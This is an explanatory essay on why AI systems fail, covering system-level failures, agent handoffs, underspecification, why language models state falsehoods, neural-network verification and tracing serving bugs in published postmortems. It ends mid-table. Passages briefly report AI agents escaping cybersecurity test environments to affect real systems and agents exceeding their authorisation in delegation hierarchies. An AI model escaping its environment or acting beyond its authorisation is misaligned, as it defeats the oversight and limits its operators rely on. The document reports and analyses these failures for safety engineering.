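The idea applies especially well to learned components, because they make mistakes in normal operation. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes an image classifier that distinguished bears from dogs partly by looking for snow in the background. Since learned perception will never be perfect, the report recommends designing the rest of the system to allow for its mistakes. If a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down. This requirement applies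 to the car as a whole, and a better score for the vision model does not satisfy it.

### Systems that contain a model

Pan and colleagues give an example from maintenance work. An AI assistant retrieves a procedure that a newer one has replaced, its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. In their view, no component appears to have failed when considered alone.

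Whether every component worked depends on what each had to do. If the search tool had to find the text that best matched the question, the model had to explain that text accurately, and the technician had to follow the assistant's instructions, then all three succeeded. Separate tests of the search tool and the model could have scored this case as a success. But no person or component was required to check whether the procedure was still in force.

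The critics' reply is stronger here than it was for Ariane. A model that calls a document current without evidence has made an unsupported claim, and many people would call that a model error. But the company could also fix the problem by deleting replaced procedures from the search index, attaching dates to the retrieved text, or having the technician confirm the version number. Choosing among these is a decision about the whole system, and if nobody makes it, each team can reasonably assume that another team is doing the check.

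#### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues sort the failures of AI systems into four levels.

| Level | Typical failures | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | Wrong prediction, unsupported statement, failed search or tool | Validation, source checks, monitoring for drift |
| 2. Operational loop | Wrong tool, outdated memory, skipped check, endless retries | Fixed sequences of steps, rollback, escalation to a person |
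| 3. Agent's conduct | Unauthorised, dishonest or irreversible action | Minimal permissions, independent approval, an off switch |
| 4. Network and governance | Information lost between agents, shared errors, cascades, bad incentives | Independent verification, preserved dissent, automatic cut-offs |

Levels 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. Level 2 covers whether the agent carried out its checks and stopped when its rules required it to, while level 3 covers whether the resulting actions were authorised. An agent could run every check in its instructions and still delete the wrong customer's files if none of the checks covered deletion.

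One incident can involve all four levels. In some recent cybersecurity evaluations, AI agents escaped their test environments and affected real systems. In the scheme, the agent's discovery of a way out belongs to level 1, its continued activity beyond the intended boundary to level 2, the unauthorised effects to level 3, and the weak oversight of the test to level 4. Placing the discovery at level 1 is debatable, because the agent was arguably showing skill and the flaw was in the test environment. The scheme is more useful as a checklist of places to look than as a way to assign each incident to a single level.

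Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but giving the agent no more authority than untrusted software. A separate program that the agent cannot override has to enforce these limits, because the agent may not follow an instruction in a prompt.

#### Losses across handoffs

The Mars lander's engineers lost a sentence when they passed requirements from one document to another. Chains of AI agents can lose information the same way, because each agent usually receives a summary of the previous agent's work. If each handoff had an independent 95% chance of preserving a detail, the detail would survive five handoffs 77% of the time and ten handoffs 60% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and real losses may be concentrated in one bad summary.

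Information theory sets a limit on what later agents can add. Let *X* be the fact in question, *Y* the first agent's report, and *Z* the conclusion of a second agent that sees only *Y*. With *I* standing for the amount of information that one quantity carries about another,

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

The second agent cannot recover what the first one left out unless it gets new evidence. Pan and colleagues cite a related result by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), who found that without new outside signals, a chain of agents can do worse than one ideal decision-maker with the same information. Real models are not ideal decision-makers, so a second agent may still help by catching the first one's arithmetic mistake. But to help, it needs either a real check to perform or access to the original sources.

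Pan and colleagues report experiments by Xu and colleagues (2026) in which agents delegated work down a hierarchy. In some centralised hierarchies, agents exceeded their authorisation more often as the number of levels grew, even when they completed more of their tasks. A company that measured only completed tasks would have seen the added levels as an improvement.

A system of agents can fail even when every agent follows its instructions. For example, a customer might ask for a refund on one damaged item. The first agent passes this on as "resolve the customer's refund", the second as "refund the order", and the third refunds everything in the order. Pan and colleagues advise checking every consequential action against the original authorisation rather than the version that reached the last agent.

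If all agents report to one coordinator, it becomes a single point of failure. If they all talk to each other, they may settle on a false consensus, so Pan and colleagues would have them record their judgements separately before comparing them. Controlled experiments can reveal these mechanisms, but estimating how often they cause failures in use requires records of the handoffs, the sources behind each claim and the number of tasks attempted.

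## Why learned behaviour lacks a full specification

Unlike the Mars lander, whose engineers lost a written requirement, a trained model may never have had a full specification. Developers use machine learning mostly for tasks that people can do but cannot describe precisely, such as recognising a pedestrian or answering a question in plain English. Testers therefore have little except more examples to check an output against, and anyone who wants a proof must first find an exact property to prove.

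### How training sets behaviour

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. In a simple design, each inner layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds some constants and replaces any negative result with zero:

$$v_i = \max(0,\; W_i v_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here *v*<sub>*i*−1</sub> holds the numbers entering layer *i*, *W<sub>i</sub>* the layer's weights and *b<sub>i</sub>* its constants. The last layer gives the answer, for example one probability for "pedestrian" and another for "no pedestrian".

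Training starts from random weights and a set of labelled examples. A loss function turns each answer into a penalty. A common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. At *p* = 0.2 the loss is 1.61, and at *p* = 0.9 it is 0.11. The training program works out how the average loss *L* would change if each weight *w* rose slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

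$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The step size is *η*, and the program repeats the step many times. Developers choose the examples, the loss and the network's layout, but nobody chooses the individual weights. The procedure refers only to pixels and labels and includes no definition of a pedestrian.

The code that runs the finished network can be short, and engineers could prove it correct as they do other programs. The proof would show that the code multiplies, adds and compares as the formula requires, but not that the function it computes is right for the task. The proof would still hold if someone replaced the trained weights with random ones and the network began to classify lamp posts as pedestrians.

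### Recognising a pedestrian

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) examined whether machine learning could meet each software requirement of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on malfunctioning electronics. The standard assumes that engineers specify a component's safety requirements completely and then check each stage of the design against the stage before, but a pedestrian detector has no complete specification to start from.

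Defining a pedestrian as "a person on foot" is enough for a driver, but a program has to identify the person from pixels. A rule based on two legs misses someone in a long coat or behind a parked car, and it wrongly matches a life-size advertisement on the side of a bus. Each exception needs another rule, and the new rules tend to rely on words like "person" that are just as hard to define. Salay and Czarnecki point to evidence that rules capture human categories only partly, and that people also need examples.

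Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is not a specification. A specification covers every input, including the ones nobody thought of, whereas a training set gives the right answer only for the images in it. Those images may not represent what the car will encounter, because dangerous situations are often rare, so the set may contain few of them, and the streets can change after the developers stop collecting images. Training doesn't count as verification either, because it fits the model to these same examples.

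Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the standard's checking methods would still apply, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods no longer apply. With a specification but a model that nobody can interpret, nearly all the testing methods still apply, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do, because reviewers cannot follow the model's logic. A neural network that detects pedestrians usually lacks a specification and cannot be interpreted.

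They suggest using partial specifications to recover some of this. Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but an engineer can require, for example, that a pedestrian two metres tall in one video frame is not ten metres tall in the next. A program can check such a rule, but the rule excludes only a small share of the possible mistakes.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Without a full specification, developers usually judge a model on held-out examples, which they set aside before training. These normally come from the same source as the training data, so a good score is evidence of how the model will perform on more data from that source. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes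 a network trained on German road signs that recognises 96.5% of German signs, 88.2% of Belgian ones and 81.5% of Chinese ones. The Belgian and Chinese tests contained only sign types also found in the German set.

One cause of such drops is a misleading clue in the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious patches. The marks predicted cancer in the training photographs, so a model had to use them to get the best possible test score.

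D'Amour and colleagues focused more on a cause that remains when the data contain no such trap. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with equally good test scores, because it then has no way to select the one that will work in use. Suppose, for example, that a model adds two weighted inputs, the inputs happen to be equal in every training example, and the correct output is that shared value.

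| Weights | Output for inputs 5 and 5 | Output for inputs 5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 and 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 and −2 | 5 | 7 |

All three models have zero loss, and no amount of further data with equal inputs would distinguish them. Which one the developer gets may depend on the random initial weights.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in real systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patient records. They trained models with production-grade procedures, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and the models scored about the same on the ordinary test. They then ran stress tests on behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. A stress test might add noise to the images, use data from a different instrument, score each group of patients separately, or change the input in a way that should not affect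 the answer.

In every application, models with matching test scores performed differently from one another on the stress tests. This spread points to underspecification. If the only problem had been that the new conditions were harder, or that the models relied on a misleading clue, they should all have got worse by similar amounts.

The finding is another reason not to assume that one version's reliability record applies to the next. Retraining with the same data and code may produce a model that gets the same test score but behaves differently in use. If some of the models with equal scores behave well, developers can choose one of them without losing test accuracy. The experiments predate today's chatbots, so they cannot show how large the effect is in those systems.

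### Why language models state falsehoods

Language models are first trained to give high probability to the text in a huge collection of documents. The loss used in this stage, called pretraining, measures resemblance to the documents, not truth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would produce false statements even if every document were free of errors. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

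Their argument connects writing to the easier task of deciding whether a statement is valid. Imagine a quiz in which half of the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are drawn at random from a set *E* of plausible falsehoods. A language model can take this quiz if we count it as accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of falsehoods in *E*. Suppose it wrongly accepts a share *a* of the falsehoods and wrongly rejects a share *b* of the valid statements.

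1. The accepted falsehoods number *a*|*E*|, and each has a probability above 1/|*E*|. The model therefore writes one of them with a probability of at least *a*.
2. The rejected valid statements make up a share *b* of the training text. A well-calibrated model gives rejected statements about that much probability in total. The valid ones can take up very little of it, since each has at most 1/|*E*|, so most of it goes to falsehoods.

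The quiz error rate is (*a* + *b*)/2. Adding the two parts gives

$$\text{falsehood rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{quiz error rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to accepted statements and the share of the training text that they make up. If both subtracted terms are small, a 10% error rate on the quiz means that at least about 20% of the model's statements are false. For birthdays |*V*|/|*E*| is indeed small, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Pretraining also tends to keep *δ* small, since a model with a large gap could lower its loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

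Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that is missing from its training data. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that the falsehood rate should be at least about the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a net are each the only one of their species, the next catch has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species. In the same way, the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appeared.

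So if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the expected falsehood rate on birthdays is at least about 20%. The exact theorem also subtracts an allowance for chance, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. This lowers the guaranteed minimum to about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million, before subtracting *δ*.

Models also produce falsehoods for reasons other than missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". A related model that spells the word out letter by letter before answering correctly counts one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to a model poorly suited to the task, and they list mistakes in the training data and unfamiliar questions as further causes of falsehoods.

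#### Grading that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues think many falsehoods remain because of how the field grades its models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined grade this way, and the tenth may give "I don't know" less credit than an answer containing a falsehood.

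Two hypothetical models take a test of 100 questions, and both get the same 60 right. On the other 40, Model A replies "I don't know", while Model B guesses and gets 10 right.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 9 | 60 | −200 |

With no penalty, a developer who picks the higher score picks the model that gave 30 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence target *t*, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

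$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty of 9 corresponds to a target of 90%. They want established tests to adopt this rule, because they expect a few extra tests for falsehoods to have little influence while all the prominent ones still reward guessing.

A model that abstains gives no answer instead of a false one. If Cursor's bot had replied that it did not know why people were being logged out, customers would still have lacked an explanation, but they would have known that they lacked one. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the specification. Abstention also helps only if the model's confidence is a good indicator of whether it is right. Letting the model search for documents reduces falsehoods, but the same grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

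#### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Theorems like these depend mainly on calibration, so they don't show that AI can never stop making things up, as people often assume. An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala includes this condition in its title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text, so *δ* is large and the bound does not imply any errors. Further training can also move a chatbot away from calibration.

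"Hallucinate" also has an unusual meaning in the earlier theorem. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the framework has no notion of truth beyond the documents. A fact is any statement that the source of the documents could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" if it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks. The framework also has no users asking questions, although the 2025 paper adds them.

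Still, few people would pay for a product like the counterexample. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work which found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Developers can therefore reduce falsehoods by making a model refuse more often. None of these theorems shows how many more refusals that would take in a chatbot that people still found useful, and it seems this would have to be measured.

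### What can be proved about a trained network

A proof needs an exact property, and the most common choice avoids the question of what a pedestrian looks like. A network is locally robust at an input *x* if small changes to *x* never change its label. Formally, for a tolerance *ε*, every input *x*′ that satisfies

$$\max_i |x_i - x'_i| \le \varepsilon$$

must get the same label as *x*. For a photograph, this means that nobody can change the label by making each pixel value slightly higher or lower. The property requires consistency and nothing more. A network that labels a particular pedestrian as a lamp post can be perfectly robust at that photograph.

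Testing cannot cover all the inputs within the tolerance, so a verifier calculates limits on the output instead. Consider a tiny network with one input *x*, two inner values and one output *y*:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \quad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \quad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose a verifier must prove that *y* stays below 1.5 whenever *x* is between −1 and 1. Each inner value lies between 0 and 1, so a first pass shows only that *y* lies between 0 and 2, which is too loose. The verifier then splits the problem by the sign of *x*. If *x* is positive or zero, *h*<sub>2</sub> is 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is negative, *h*<sub>1</sub> is 0 and *y* is again at most 1. These cases cover every *x* in the range, so the property holds.

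Each unit that can switch between zero and a positive value may double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could be 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. Practical verifiers depend on finding tight limits early, so they can settle large groups of cases at once.

#### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One version used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which engineers explored replacing with 45 small networks that need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers with plain meanings (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and gives one of five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. People can therefore write useful requirements for these networks, but not for a pedestrian detector.

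Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a verifier and used it to check ten properties of prototype networks. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault somewhere between the simulated points. Some of the results were:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
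| Advise a strong right turn if an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | Proved for the one network checked |
| Never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | False for 35 of 36 networks |
| After "weak left", with large vertical separation, advise only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network checked |
| Never advise a strong turn if vertical separation is large | No answer within the time limit |

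The fourth row exposed a disagreement with the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. In the third row, the requirement was wrong. On review, the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. Even with only five meaningful inputs, the engineers needed a verifier to discover that one of their requirements was not what they wanted.

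The ten properties do not include a guarantee that the aircraft will not collide. Proving that would require a mathematical model of how both aircraft move after each piece of advice, and Katz and colleagues left this for later work.

#### The 2026 competition

Verifiers have improved a great deal since. Reluplex needed about 110 hours in total to prove one property for 41 of the ACAS Xu networks and ran out of time on four more. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of just under two minutes per question. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Its results on six sets of questions show what makes verification hard.

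| Networks | Parameters | Proved | False | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road-sign recognisers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

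Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, mainly weights. These rows show that size is only part of the difficulty. The tool proved everything asked about VGG16, where some questions allowed only a single pixel to change. It left more than a third of the questions about the transformers unsettled, although these networks are about 2,000 times smaller. Most chatbots are built on transformers, but the ones in the competition had only two or three layers. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion parameters, over 4,000 times as many as VGG16. The rows are not a survey of how robust networks are, because the organisers of several sets removed easy questions beforehand.

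The road-sign row includes the network that scored 96.5% on German signs. No tool proved any robustness property for any network in that set. Training for robustness can also reduce accuracy. Among image classifiers trained so that verifiers could handle them, one network classified 83.5% of images correctly, and a verifier could prove that it stayed correct on 66.0% of images when each pixel might change by up to 2 levels out of 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

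The sentence classifiers come closest to a chatbot. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies the list. The region checked is a box around the lists for a set of computer-generated rewordings, and a real user's wording may fall outside it.

The verifiers have bugs as well. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting a verdict of "proved" requires trust in the tool. One entrant produced 955 incorrect results, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples, and even the winner produced one. Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second and had no incorrect results in the main track. Another tool, ACT, finished tenth overall but reported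 proofs for all 200 transformer questions. The designers of that question set had removed most of the questions with known counterexamples, and they acknowledge that it may therefore not expose false proofs.

Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds numbers, so a result close to the boundary may change. The same sort of mismatch undermined the proof of binary search. The organisers hope eventually to require every "proved" verdict to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

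### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees about what an AI system does to the world, a much broader goal than robustness to altered pixels. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a guaranteed limit on the probability of harm, that holds if the world model is accurate. For ACAS Xu, the world model would describe how aircraft fly, and the specification would set a minimum distance between them.

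One argument in favour is that a safety specification can be much smaller than a full one, because it has to describe the harms to exclude but not what a good answer looks like. The verifier may not need to analyse a huge network, because the framework also allows checks while the system runs, so a small program could approve or block each proposed action. Another route is to have the AI write an ordinary program for the task and prove things about that program. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this as a research direction and illustrates its limits with the example of a physicist, who can usually write down a rocket-steering algorithm they have discovered but not how they recognise their own mother.

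Sceptics can reply that the specification still has the pedestrian problem, because a rule against injuring people needs definitions of a person and an injury in terms that the world model can express. Building the world model is at least as difficult. The Singapore document is favourable to the idea but describes such models as still challenging to construct. Learning one from data does not avoid the difficulty. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of learned models that AI systems use for planning, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make such a model safe to rely on, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. If the world model omits something important, the system can do harm even though the theorem is true, just as the seL4 proof was true of a kernel that could crash.

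A broader objection comes from impossibility theorems. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no universal procedure for certifying the safety of highly capable general AI can be at once infallible, complete and fast enough to be practical. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches the related result that no fixed verifier can certify every case of acceptable behaviour once the cases become complex enough.

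These theorems rule out a universal checker that could take any finished AI system and always return the right verdict, but they don't rule out proofs about particular systems. Similar limits apply to ordinary programs, yet seL4 has a proof because its engineers had to verify only one kernel, not every possible program. A verifier may also be useful even if it refuses to approve some safe actions. The second paper favours checking individual cases over trying to describe all acceptable behaviour, which is close to what the framework's supporters propose.

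The practical objection is stronger, though how strong depends on the task. Engineers already have good mathematical models of flight and electrical grids, and they can state many of the dangers as numbers. For a support bot, a company could enforce a rule that no refund exceeds the purchase price, or that every policy the bot quotes appears word for word in an approved list. Such a rule might well have stopped the false email from Cursor's bot. It would not stop the bot from quoting a real policy to a customer it doesn't cover, and nobody has a world model that exactly defines "this reply will mislead her".

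## Tracing a wrong answer to chip, code or training

Customers usually can't tell whether a wrong answer came from the trained weights or from a chip, compiler or routing rule that altered the calculation. Engineers who control the whole system often can, by changing one layer at a time and keeping the rest fixed.

### Five steps

| Step | If the wrong answer goes away | If it stays |
|---|---|---|
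| 1. Freeze the weights, the input and the settings, and repeat the request | Something else varies, such as random word choice or other traffic on the server | Bad luck in a single run is not the cause |
| 2. Run the same request on other chips | The weights and input alone don't cause it, so suspect the first chip or the software written for it | A single bad chip is not the cause |
| 3. Compare with a slow reference implementation | The fault is in the fast code, its compiler or the chip | The shortcuts in the fast code are not the cause |
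| 4. Undo recent deployments one at a time | The change just undone helped to trigger it | That change alone is not the cause |
| 5. Put older weights into the same system | Training introduced it | It predates the latest training, or comes from the input |

Besides the customer's question, the model receives hidden instructions from the company (the "system prompt"), earlier messages and any retrieved documents. To freeze all of this input, engineers save the exact sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads and writes.

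A reference implementation is a plain program that follows the model's formulas without the shortcuts that make commercial serving fast. Its text may differ from the fast version's for harmless reasons, so it is better to give both programs the same preceding text and compare the probabilities they assign to the next token.

Training comes last because retraining is expensive and changes many behaviours at once. Training may still be the most likely cause, especially of a single false statement in fluent prose. The earlier steps are more useful when wrong answers suddenly become common or look strange.

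OpenAI's engineers took most of these steps in October 2025, after users complained that its coding agent, Codex, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how they tested each type of hardware, found slight problems on some older machines and removed them. They also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn pieces of code on or off, to reduce the number of possible causes. When they compared the raw tokens reaching the model across months of software versions, they found only two extra line breaks, which they judged harmless. They found no single large fault that explained the complaints. One real bug, in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose, made it switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

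The steps can mislead if two faults are present. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes a case in which a database that ChatGPT searches was crashing rather than returning wrong answers. The engineers ruled out hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They then used a script to sort every crash from the previous year and found two groups, one of which came from a single machine whose processor miscalculated. Weeks of stress tests on that machine never reproduced the fault, so a simple rerun would have made the machine look sound.

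The other group came from an 18-year-old bug in a widely used library. The bug caused a crash only if a signal arrived within a window of about a ten-billionth of a second, so each use of the faulty code had about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing. But a busy machine could run that code 10,000 times a second, enough to cause a crash about every three hours.

### Why identical requests can get different answers

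A language model gives each possible next token a probability. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks among the tokens, and at temperature zero it always picks the most probable one. The same prompt should then produce the same text every time, but on commercial servers the text often varies.

The differences start with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model's calculation contains a huge number of these sums, so adding the numbers in a different order can slightly change the probabilities.

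Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel operations on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) quotes this explanation and rejects it for most language-model serving. A graphics processor that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time. The variation usually comes from the batch, the group of customers' requests that a server processes together, because the server's code divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one customer's request can change the rounding in another's answer. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues also fit this account, since they varied the batch size and the hardware.

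Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, and most differences of this kind are probably as harmless.

Rounding changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Models that reason at length before answering are more vulnerable, because one early flip can change thousands of later tokens. Yuan and colleagues tested one such model on a 30-problem mathematics competition, using 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points with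 the usual 16-bit arithmetic and zero with 32-bit arithmetic. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation with 16-bit arithmetic was only about 1 point, so the small size of the first test explains much of the variation.

#### What deterministic serving fixes

Thinking Machines Lab wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman answers came out identical. In a test with a smaller model, the routines increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. The identical results hold only for one combination of hardware and software, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists chip models, drivers and library updates among the things that can change the arithmetic. Fixing the random seed is no substitute for these routines because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls the random choice among tokens, not the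 calculation of their probabilities.

Deterministic serving makes the first diagnostic step much more useful, because any difference between two runs is then worth investigating. It doesn't make the answers right. If a model gives a wrong date a probability of 51% and the right date 49%, a deterministic server at temperature zero returns the wrong date every time, and the model still gets a perfect consistency score. Ordinary sampling would return the right date about half the time.

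Numerical differences can also affect the weights. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The program that writes the answers may round differently from the program that updates the weights. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, this mismatch made the model's scores collapse partway through training. The scores did not collapse when the two programs' numerical results matched bit for bit, or when a statistical correction allowed for the difference.

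### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Amazon Trainium chips and Google TPUs. In August 2025, users began to complain of worse answers. The following month, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three faults, none of them in the model weights.

| Fault | Began | Main fix or rollback | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
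| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | Serving code |
| Corrupted token probabilities | 25 August | 2 September | Configuration of the TPU servers |
| Most probable token dropped | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September | Compiler |

The first fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how servers shared traffic increased that share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up questions tended to go to the same server as the first, so some customers got many bad answers and others got none. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted.

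The second fault came from a bad setting on the TPU servers. An optimisation meant only to save time occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The language switching in Codex looked similar but came from a different bug at a different company, so symptoms alone don't reliably identify the cause.

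#### The token that disappeared

The third fault began with an earlier bug. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that their TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when it should have chosen that token. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to a precision mismatch. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits because that is the native format of the chip's vector processor.

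As a simplified example, suppose token A has a probability of 40.10% and token B has 40.00%. The 16-bit format rounds both to 40.04%. A 32-bit operation picks A as the most probable token, but a 16-bit operation treats the two as tied and may pick B. When two parts of the program pick different tokens this way, the most probable token can be dropped from the candidates.

In August 2025 the engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch. They believed this fixed the root cause, so they also removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault. The program used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly. Its errors should have affected only the least probable candidates, but a compiler bug made it return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so it could drop the most probable token.

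The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. The engineers reproduced the fault with a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors, which suggested that the problem was in the TPU compiler rather than the model.

Rolling back deployments identified the cause less clearly. On 4 September, the engineers rolled back the August change for the affected Haiku 3.5 model, which presumably restored the workaround. If they had stopped there, they might have blamed the new code for a compiler fault. They switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, which made serving slightly less efficient, and worked with the compiler's developers on a fix.

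#### Why the tests missed all three

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. It says these tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one bad token may not change a score.

The tests were also too noisy. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and cuts their success rate from 80% to 40%. The overall rate falls by only about 0.3 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. Testers would need more than 60,000 questions for the drop to be twice the typical noise. A test that runs on a correctly configured server will miss a routing error however many questions it has. Anthropic has said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

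Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read, and the mix of symptoms across platforms looked like random variation. On 9 September, Anthropic's public incident log *Model output quality* (2025) listed two bugs as resolved while the company was still investigating complaints about another model, Opus 4.1.

### Unchanged weights in a worse product

Claude Code users complained again in early 2026. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, all in layers above the model.

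| Change | In effect | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Product setting |
| Program kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Application code |
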